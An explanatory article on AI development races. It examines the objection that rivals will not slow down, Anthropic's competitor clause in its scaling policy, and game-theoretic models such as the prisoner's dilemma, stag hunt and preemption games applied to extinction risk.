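# AI development races with extinction risk, and the objection that rivals will not slow down

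## What does "if we slow down, others won't" claim?

In an AI development race, companies or states each try to build more capable AI systems before their rivals do. Many researchers, and some executives at these companies, think such systems could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Slowing development is one precaution, and the usual objection to it is that if we slow down, others won't. Developers and governments use this objection to argue that restraint by one party alone is pointless, or even harmful.

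The heads of two leading AI developers gave a version of the objection at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, a report that week in the newsletter Transformer, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that "maybe it would be good to have a slightly slower pace" than the one he expected. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, saying "I would prefer that." On another panel, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a full pause if every company and every country joined in, and he answered "I think so." Neither man thought that his company could slow down alone. Hassabis said that a pause would require "international collaboration", and Amodei thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. In the World Economic Forum's account of their joint session, Amodei describes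 humanity's self-destruction as a risk that "if we all work together we can address".

Amodei agreed to a slightly slower pace, while Hassabis endorsed the pause, but only if everybody took part. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, an economic model of such races, quote Amodei's "I would prefer that" as if he had agreed to the pause.

The frontier is the capability level of the most advanced developer. A developer races when it develops at full speed. It can slow down in three ways. It pauses when it halts development but could resume, stops when it ends development for good, and paces when it advances only as fast as safety research does. Amodei called for pacing in a September 2026 essay.

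### Loss, futility and a worse winner

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe the objection as a firm's worry that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. They attribute versions of it to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) and the economist Tyler Cowen (2026). The objection conflates three claims that each need different evidence.

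The loss claim, that whoever slows down loses money or power, is the easiest to believe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but this is a chief executive's account of his own company. A proper test would compare how a developer's revenue, market share, hiring and distance from the frontier changed after a slowdown with how they changed at rivals that kept going. Even a large loss would not show whether slowing down makes a disaster less likely.

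The futility claim is that slowing down leaves the risk unchanged, because a rival advances anyway. Cowen came close to it in The Free Press in the summer of 2026. When a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, he answered "Not much." He expected economic and political circumstances to affect the exact speed, but thought "the logic of artificial intelligence" would do more than anything else to set the pace. Cowen was writing about the whole field rather than one firm's rivals, and by allowing some variation in speed he stopped short of strict futility, which requires the dangerous capability to arrive on the same date, and in an equally dangerous form, whether or not the developer slows down.

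Testing this claim requires knowing how far behind the nearest rival is, how long it would take to reach the level where the leader stopped, and whether it would change pace once it noticed the halt. If the rival is a year behind, the leader's halt delays the frontier by up to a year, and safety researchers could use that time. The rival's progress may also depend partly on the leader's. Amodei concedes this when he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If he is right, holding back should slow the field at least a little.

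The worse-winner claim is that a less careful developer would take the lead. Amodei applies this claim to states. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gives is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His other reasons are the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. The worry about authoritarian states, which is central to American arguments about China, is partly about who would hold power if AI worked as intended, so measures of accident risk would not fully capture it. For companies, the relevant evidence is how the likely new leader tests its models, how it guards them against theft, and whether it holds back a model that fails its tests.

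The futility claim and the worse-winner claim are hard to reconcile. If the risk of disaster is the same whoever leads, no winner is worse in that respect. If a careless leader raises the risk, then how careful developers are matters, and so would any change in the rival's conduct. People who use both arguments probably mean the weaker claim that slowing down unilaterally gains little time and reduces safety somewhat. Whether that is true depends on how large each effect is.

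### The competitor clause in Anthropic's policy

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote the objection into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptably low. That commitment held regardless of what other developers did.

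Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, split the commitment into a plan that the company expects to carry out whatever its competitors do and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. The company's reason is "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. The prediction about pace is the worse-winner claim, and the prediction about safety research is the loss claim, applied to influence instead of money. The argument rests on a forecast, since Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

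An appendix lists when Anthropic will delay. One case is that Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and it will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Another case is that Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it can. If a competitor only adopts a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

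Neither promise to delay covers the situation the objection describes. If one careless rival is close behind, Anthropic has no clear lead and cannot have strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

Later versions kept these commitments. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it remained free to pause whenever it judged this appropriate, as it had been under version 3.0. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix does not cover. This expresses willingness but binds the company to very little. Version 3.4 also has a different test for a highly capable model, which is met if either the company's models could replace all its research scientists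 and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because AI now does much of the research.

People disagree about how large a change this was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that earlier versions already reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have taken the old policy as a promise to pause even if others did not. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports a further reason for the change. Under the old rules, a high capability level would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that it had reached one. If so, the loss claim bears on safety after all, because fear of the loss could distort what a company reports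 about its models.

Version 3.0 has a procedure for futility arguments. Anthropic may defend a decision to go ahead partly on the ground that its own systems add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it does so while the industry-wide risk is high, it has to describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. Where the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. The argument depends heavily on whether other developers' risks are in fact unavoidable. That depends on how those developers would respond to a slowdown, which is usually analysed with game theory.

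### Profits, hazards and best replies

In an invented example, two developers, A and B, have equally capable systems. Each earns a flow profit, meaning profit per unit of time, of $10 billion a year. If only one develops for another year, its flow profit rises to $12 billion and the other's falls to $7 billion. If both develop, their systems stay equally capable and each still earns $10 billion a year.

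Discounting converts later profit into its value today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth exp(−1) dollars today, or about 37 cents. A permanent flow of $10 billion a year is worth $10 billion/0.10, or $100 billion.

The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that disaster has not yet happened. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of disaster in that period is 1 − exp(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because the hazard in later months applies only if no disaster has happened earlier. Over ten years, the same hazard gives H = 1.2 and a probability of 70%. The formula can also be used to quantify the worse-winner claim. If a less careful developer took the lead and the hazard rose to 1.5%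 a month, the one-year probability would rise from 11% to 16%.

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models put these pieces together in the same way. A firm's payoff is the sum over all future dates t of

exp(−rt − H(t)) × π(t),

where r is the discount rate, H(t) the cumulative hazard up to date t, and π(t) the flow profit at that date. Since disaster ends all profits, a hazard works like extra impatience. With a permanent hazard of 2% a year, the flow of $10 billion is worth 10/(0.10 + 0.02), or $83 billion, instead of $100 billion.

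In *Racing to Ruin* the hazard comes only from advancing the frontier and ends when the advance ends, which is a transition risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* systems that have outrun safety research stay dangerous even while development is on hold, which is a state risk. The example assumes a transition risk. Each developer either stops now or races for one year and then stops. The hazard depends only on the frontier, so it is the same whether one developer races or both do, and a disaster wipes out both firms. Leaving aside profits during the year itself, A's payoffs in billions of dollars are:

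| | Hazard of 1% a month | Hazard of 2% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 100 | 100 |
| A races, B stops | 106 | 94 |
| A stops, B races | 62 | 55 |
| Both race | 89 | 79 |

For example, the figure of 94 comes from multiplying $120 billion, the value of a flow of $12 billion a year, by a 79% chance of surviving the year.

A best reply is a player's best choice given what the others do. At a hazard of 1% a month, A's best reply is to race whatever B does, since racing gives A a payoff of 106 rather than 100 if B stops, and 89 rather than 62 if B races. At 2% a month, A does best to stop if B stops and to race if B races. A's best reply to B stopping changes at a hazard of about 1.5% a month, where the risk of disaster cancels the gain from leading alone.

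In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. At 1% a month the only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would earn more if both stopped. At 2% a month there are two equilibria in which neither developer randomises. In one both race, and in the other both stop. Strict futility is true in this example once B races. A would then lose $24 billion by stopping, without changing the hazard.

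Timing also matters. Suppose the hazard is 2% a month and B decides after seeing what A did. B could announce that it will race whatever A does. If A believed this, A would race too, and their strategies would form an equilibrium. But if A stopped, B would get $94 billion by racing and $100 billion by stopping, so carrying out the threat would cost B $6 billion. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every threat and promise would be worth carrying out at every later point, and B's threat would not be. That leaves the equilibrium in which A stops, and B sees this and stops too. At 1% a month B's threat is credible, because racing after A stops earns B $106 billion.

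### A forecast about rivals and a rival's reply

"Others won't" can be a forecast that a rival will race, or a claim about what the rival would do if the developer slowed down. The two lead to different decisions. Suppose the hazard is 2% a month and developers A and B choose at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice. A has to guess what B will do, and should stop only if it thinks B is at least 81% likely to stop, because falling behind costs A $24 billion while racing needlessly costs it only $6 billion. Expecting B to race is then a good reason for A to race, even if A would much prefer both to stop. If B can see A stop and respond, that forecast is no longer enough to justify racing, because A's choice affects B's. A has to consider what B would find worthwhile once A has stopped.

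The same division appears in *Racing to Ruin*. When the risk is low relative to the profits from development, a firm in the model keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, the firm wants to stop if and only if the rival stops too.

Forecasts of racing can make themselves true. At 2% a month, if A and B each expect the other to race, both race and both forecasts prove correct. An outsider would see two firms that never slowed down. He would see the same at 1% a month, where neither firm would slow down even after the other had. A record of racing therefore cannot show that rivals would ignore a slowdown. Showing that requires a good estimate of what they stand to gain and lose, or an actual slowdown to observe. In November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic was pausing the general release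 of new advanced models. That pause is one candidate, although a company can hold back a release while development continues.

People in the industry make different forecasts. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until developers have shared safety standards. Amodei thinks that rivals respond to example. He reports that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, and the practices involved are probably much easier to accept than losing a year of development. If rivals copy easy precautions but not burdensome ones, the anecdote is consistent with his view that a pause is infeasible.

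Anthropic's competitor clause is a conditional reply of the same kind, since the company promises to match its rivals' caution once it has strong evidence that all of them are cautious. Suppose every leading developer adopted that clause and none had a clear lead. If all of them could show that they had contained the risk, each would have to keep to that standard, but if none could, they could all go on racing without breaking the clause.

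## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. RAND, an American research organisation, developed the thought experiment in the 1950s, according to *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an issue of RAND's newsletter. Abraham, Kavner and Moon read the AI race this way in a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. On this reading, racing is a dominant strategy, meaning a best reply to anything the rival might do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this reading to people who favour racing, and disputes it.

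If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, then it is accurate to predict that rivals will not slow down, even if every developer wishes they all would. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely disaster is when neither of two developers races, when only one does, and when both do.

### Four games from one table of prizes

Suppose two developers each choose once between racing and slowing, without seeing the other's choice. If they act alike, each gets a prize worth 50. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. A disaster leaves both with nothing, so a developer's expected payoff is its prize multiplied by the chance of no disaster. The table keeps the prizes fixed and varies the risk of disaster. All the numbers are illustrative.

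| Risk of disaster if both slow / one races / both race | Payoff if both slow | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff from slowing alone | Payoff if both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% / 10% / 15% | 49 | 81 | 9 | 42.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2% / 50% / 60% | 49 | 45 | 5 | 20 | Stag hunt |
| 2% / 40% / 95% | 49 | 54 | 6 | 2.5 | Chicken |
| 2% / 50% / 95% | 49 | 45 | 5 | 2.5 | Harmony |

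With the lowest risks, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. A developer that races gets 81 rather than 49 if the other slows, and 42.5 rather than 9 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 42.5 each, although each would have got 49 if both had slowed.

In the stag hunt, each developer wants to match the other. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. The game has two equilibria, one where both developers slow and one where both race, and both developers prefer the first. But a developer that slows alone gets a payoff of only 5, so it should slow only if it thinks the other is at least 79% likely to do the same.

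Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. In an AI race with this structure, each developer wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and each would rather be the one that races. If both race, the risk of disaster is 95%. In one equilibrium, each developer races with a probability of 59%, and disaster follows about 53% of the time. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013), a paper on repeated two-player games, notes that scholars have used chicken to study nuclear brinkmanship.

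In the last row, slowing is better for a developer whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this harmony. The objection that others won't slow down has no force here, because a developer would slow even if it were certain that its rival would race.

Two comparisons decide which row applies. If the other developer slows, racing is the better choice when a single racer brings a disaster risk below about 46%. If the other developer races, racing is the better choice when the chance of surviving two racers is more than a fifth of the chance of surviving one. This second condition usually holds, unless the second racer adds much more danger, for example because each system could cause a disaster independently. In the earlier example of developers A and B, the hazard depended only on the frontier, so a second racer added no risk and racing was always the better response to a racer. The example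 was therefore a prisoner's dilemma at a hazard of 1% a month and a stag hunt at 2%, and could not have been chicken.

The 46% threshold is high because the payoffs in the table make a disaster no worse than winning nothing. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 instead, the threshold falls to about 23%. Two developers who agree about the risks can therefore be playing different games if one minds extinction more than the other.

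### How much safety a team gives up

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's own s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

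A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a working AI. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is an extreme form of the worse-winner claim. Its expected payoff is

P(it wins) × s + P(another team wins) × s′ × (1 − e),

where s′ is the safety level of the other team if that team wins.

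The simplest case to solve is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research when they wrote, since teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

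s = µ/(en),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, s is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity brings it down to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

The formula also shows why extra teams are dangerous here. The gain from cutting safety is the same however many rivals a team has, but the expected loss shrinks as rivals join, because a team's carelessness does harm only if it wins. A high µ reduces the danger, because skill then decides most races and a team gains little by cutting safety.

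In the model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the risk is zero in that case, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows, and a narrow lead allows very few. At low enmity, however, public knowledge can be less dangerous than private knowledge. With two teams and both enmity and µ at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

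Under private knowledge, extra teams can also lower the risk. If skill matters enough, only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend that teams merge, because extra teams raise the danger in most situations. They also recommend building trust between teams and favouring research approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

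### Racing for a prize of negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, examines how market structure affects the risk of existential catastrophe, which it calls "doom". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the paper, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. Shifting resources from speed to safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

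When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger part of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom. In UChicago Harris's account of the paper (2026), Wioletta Dziuda explains that firms take more risks "as the firms try to outpace one another". Two of the paper's three authors work at Harris, the university's public policy school.

A year earlier, one of the three had reached the opposite result. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that two players are the most dangerous number, provided that they value winning less than they fear disaster. Each player in the model decides how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win, but a disaster kills everyone if any player goes beyond an unknown threshold, so the most reckless player determines the risk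 for all. Being more careful than that player lowers the chance of winning and makes nobody safer, so in equilibrium everyone is equally reckless. When the contest is moderately sensitive to recklessness, having more rivals weakens the incentive to loosen restrictions. Loosening them by 1% adds about 0.25 percentage points to a player's chance of winning against one rival, but only 0.16 points against four. If a small technological edge almost always decides the contest, however, players choose minimal restrictions even for a prize that they value far less than survival.

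The models give different results for adding competitors because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness can cause a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a careless team does harm only if it wins, so with many rivals it has less reason to be careful. In Polborn's earlier model, a careless player endangers everyone even if it loses, and adding rivals does not reduce that risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that more labs make each lab race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same. If each extra lab brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as others join, although total risk still rises in Gan's calibrated cases. The claim that more competitors mean more danger is therefore plausible but does not always hold, and it is weakest where an AI system that came second could still cause a catastrophe.

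Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for firms in markets below that size and a negative one in markets above it, but firms still race in the larger markets.

An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a firm and losing is worth nothing, that AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe costs every firm 100. Even the winner expects 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20. With four equal firms in the race, each has a one-in-four chance of winning and expects 0.25 × 40 − 60, or −50. A firm that drops out expects −60, since the other three build AGI anyway, so all four stay in. In UChicago Harris's account, Dziuda gives the same reason for racing. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take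 part and hope to win.

The example assumes that one firm's exit leaves the risk unchanged, which is the futility claim. But a firm that knew the other three had dropped out would drop out as well, because a payoff of 0 is better than −20. The four firms are therefore in a four-player stag hunt. They race for something none of them should want only because they expect the others to race.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but its effect on the risk of doom changes direction at the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Restricting computing power may therefore increase the risk in a concentrated market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation, or a cautious public AGI project, can improve welfare in some environments.

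If one firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer pace, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that executives may call for regulation for a similar reason, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety.

The value of committing to slow down depends on how rivals respond. In the two-by-two stag hunt, a developer that visibly commits to slowing gets 49, because its rival's best reply is to slow too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival races and the committed developer gets 9. In chicken, the committed developer gets 6, but would get 54 if it committed to racing instead. Firms in the working paper can adjust their pace by degrees, so a rival may slow somewhat without stopping. The commitment must also be credible, which is difficult for a voluntary promise. Anthropic has made its commitment conditional,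 and rivals may expect other developers to revise their promises too.

### The argument that it is a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a recent post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner and a commentator named Hunter Ash. Aschenbrenner thinks any arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable because breaking out of it is too easy. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. He thinks a side that holds back could not retaliate if the other succeeded, and that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

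The post's model has two sides that either build or pause. Winning is worth W, losing costs W, and doom costs D. If neither side builds, both get 0. The side that builds first loses control of its AI with probability q, which brings doom to both. A side that builds alone therefore expects

(1 − q)W − qD,

and the side that paused expects −(1 − q)W − qD. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses from winning and losing cancel out and each expects −qD.

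Building is always the best reply to a rival that builds, because pausing would only guarantee defeat. Against a rival that pauses, building is better only if q is below W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if q is below that threshold and a stag hunt if q is above it. Ash's 50% is the threshold only if doom is as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

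This is a good answer to Ash. It also agrees with *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a set of RAND models in which adding existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. But the post's title is stronger than its argument supports, because its model still gives a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who thinks doom is unlikely enough, a point conceded in a footnote.

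Both sides' estimates of q, the probability of doom, also have to be above the threshold. Suppose each side thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, which makes the threshold 10%, but one puts q at 20% and the other at 5%. The second side will build whatever the first does, so the first side's best reply is to build too. The post's evidence that decision-makers take doom seriously enough is mixed. It cites Amodei and Elon Musk for probabilities of 10% or more, which is barely enough in this example. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the probability is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is probably "non-negligible".

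A stag hunt can also end with both sides building. At q = 20%, with doom nine times as bad as winning is good, a side should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. At q = 12%, just above the threshold, it needs to be about 81% sure that its rival will pause.

The post is right that a stag hunt never becomes a prisoner's dilemma, however bad losing is, but how bad losing is does affect how much trust a side needs. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the confidence required at q = 20% rises from 44% to about 71%. Ash's fear of losing is therefore a reason to demand strong evidence that the other side has paused. The post acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

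One commenter questioned the payoffs, arguing that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad if it means directing all the resources humanity could ever reach. The threshold would then be 50% or higher. The commenter doubted that real decision-makers reason this way, but added that fast progress towards superintelligence could decide whether a leader dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. The author replied that most government officials do not consider life extension, although heads of AI companies might. The commenter expected officials to start considering it around the time they start taking extinction seriously. The commenter's objection is probably the strongest reply to the post, because the threshold depends entirely on how people compare winning with doom, and the people who decide may stand to gain far more than the public.

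The same commenter thought that a victorious rival would be unlikely to wipe the loser out, and that most of the loser's values would probably prevail if the two sides shared many of them. Losing would then be less bad than winning is good. This does not change the threshold, but when doom is very unlikely, both sides may prefer racing together to pausing together. That game is called deadlock, and it poses no dilemma, at least for the two sides. If losing costs half of what winning gains, and doom is again nine times as bad as winning is good, both sides prefer racing together when q is below about 3%.

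Another commenter proposed a game in which everyone dies if either side builds. The author answered that this is a harmony game, and that the model produces one only when doom is certain. Doom need not be certain if the loser's AI can also cause it. If both AIs are equally dangerous and fail independently, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, pausing is the better choice whatever the other side does once q exceeds about 11%. The post's conclusions about racing therefore depend on its assumption that the first AI can defeat or prevent any later one, as well as on the probability of doom.

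### When a rival can respond

In the two-by-two games and in *Racing to the Precipice*, each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team cuts its safety a little in response to the others' cuts, but they calculate only where the process ends. No team in the model can notice that another has stopped cutting and stop too. Public information can be dangerous in the model, but it covers capabilities and not restraint, so this does not show that letting rivals see each other slow down would be dangerous.

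*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, which cannot happen if both sides make a single choice at the same moment. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' choices depended on what their opponents did and on who was ahead, but these findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered.

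Seeing a rival's choice can be enough to solve a stag hunt, as in the example of developers A and B. Polborn notes that if the players in his 2025 model moved one after another, only the safest equilibrium would remain.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that sees its rival slow down still does better by racing, with a payoff of 81 rather than 49. But it gets 81 only if the rival stays slow until the race is over. Suppose the rival can notice and start racing again, and the first developer's payoff falls linearly from 81 if the rival never responds to 42.5 if it responds immediately. Racing then beats mutual restraint only if the rival takes more than about 17% of the race to respond. Dynamic models such as Fudenberg and Koh's, in which firms keep adjusting their speed to each other's position, can be used to work out when such a response is worth making.

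## Does a catastrophe that would hit everyone deter firms from racing?

Economists first modelled technology races with an ordinary prize such as a patent. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), as described in Lee and Wilde's *Market structure and innovation* (1980), firms compete for a known stream of rewards that goes only to the first to innovate. Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982) added a smaller reward for imitators. If patents are perfect, so that imitators get nothing, each firm does more research when it has more rivals. A larger reward for imitators slows every firm down. Firms keep researching even when imitation pays as well as invention, because their rivals might never succeed.

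How hard competitors race also depends on the gap between them. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. But Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that a tiny head start can be enough to keep rivals out if a firm that is behind cannot leapfrog the leader.

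### Preemption

Fear of coming second can also make firms launch a technology too early. Suppose two firms can each launch a new product. The first to launch earns $10 billion if it launches in year one, $20 billion in year two, $30 billion in year three, $40 billion in year four and $45 billion in year five, all in today's money. The second earns $20 billion no matter when the first launches. If both launch in year five, each earns $32 billion.

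A firm without a rival would wait until year five to launch. But if firm A plans to launch then, its rival B can launch in year four and earn $40 billion. A would rather launch in year three and earn $30 billion than come second and earn $20 billion. The firms keep moving their launches earlier until year two, when launching first is worth no more than coming second. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that the threat of preemption equalises the two firms' profits in this way.

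They also found an exception, in which the gain from preempting is small enough that both firms can adopt late and be better off. In the example, if a joint launch in year five earned each firm $42 billion, neither would gain by launching earlier, as long as it expected the other to wait.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a disaster that hits both players and argues that its size does nothing to deter them. Two players compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and pays a cost I. With probability p the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are

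leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: SpV − (1 − p)D.

A player is indifferent between leading and following when these are equal. The disaster term, (1 − p)D, is the same in both payoffs and cancels, which leaves

V = I / ((1 − 2S)p).

Above this preemption threshold, each player would rather lead than follow, however large D is. Tan then works out a survival threshold, the value of V at which the leader's own expected payoff is zero:

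V = (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p).

He calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. A player there expects to lose by deploying, but expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

For example, suppose the winner takes everything, so S = 0, and let I = 10, p = 80% and D = 200. The preemption threshold is 12.5 and the survival threshold is 62.5. If V is 40, the leader expects −18 and the follower −40. If D rises to 1,000, the leader expects −178 and the follower −200. Leading is better by 22 in both cases. The survival threshold has risen to 262.5, so the suicide region is wider. (Tan's proof of this subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.)

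### When neither player has to deploy

The disaster term cancels because the follower's payoff already assumes that the rival deploys. If neither player deploys, there is no disaster and both get 0. Adding that outcome turns the model into the two-by-two games of the previous section. The table assumes that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first.

| Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival deploys | Game | V if D = 200 | V if D = 1,000 |
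|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | Harmony | Below 12.5 | Below 12.5 |
| Hold back | Deploy | Stag hunt | 12.5 to 62.5 | 12.5 to 262.5 |
| Deploy | Deploy | Prisoner's dilemma | 62.5 to 112.5 | 262.5 to 512.5 |
| Deploy | Deploy | Deadlock | Above 112.5 | Above 512.5 |

The suicide region is where the game is a stag hunt, so it has an equilibrium in which neither player deploys. A larger disaster also makes restraint easier. At V = 40 and D = 200, a player should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to do so. At D = 1,000, the threshold falls to 6%. At V = 100, raising D from 200 to 1,000 turns a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player deploys whatever the other does, into a stag hunt. The suicide region therefore widens partly because it takes in cases like this.

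Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence supports this reading. He assumes that a state that does not strike first in a nuclear standoff survives, so waiting is worth 0. He finds that a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. His formula for the nuclear threshold is the same as the one for the survival threshold in a winner-takes-all AGI race. The two cases differ only in what he assumes will happen if a player waits.

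Tan openly assumes the futility claim, that a rival will not slow down, rather than deriving it. Abraham and colleagues at RAND had found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they modelled the situation before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". He accepts that a leader with reliable evidence that its rival cannot deploy for a long time would weigh the full risk again.

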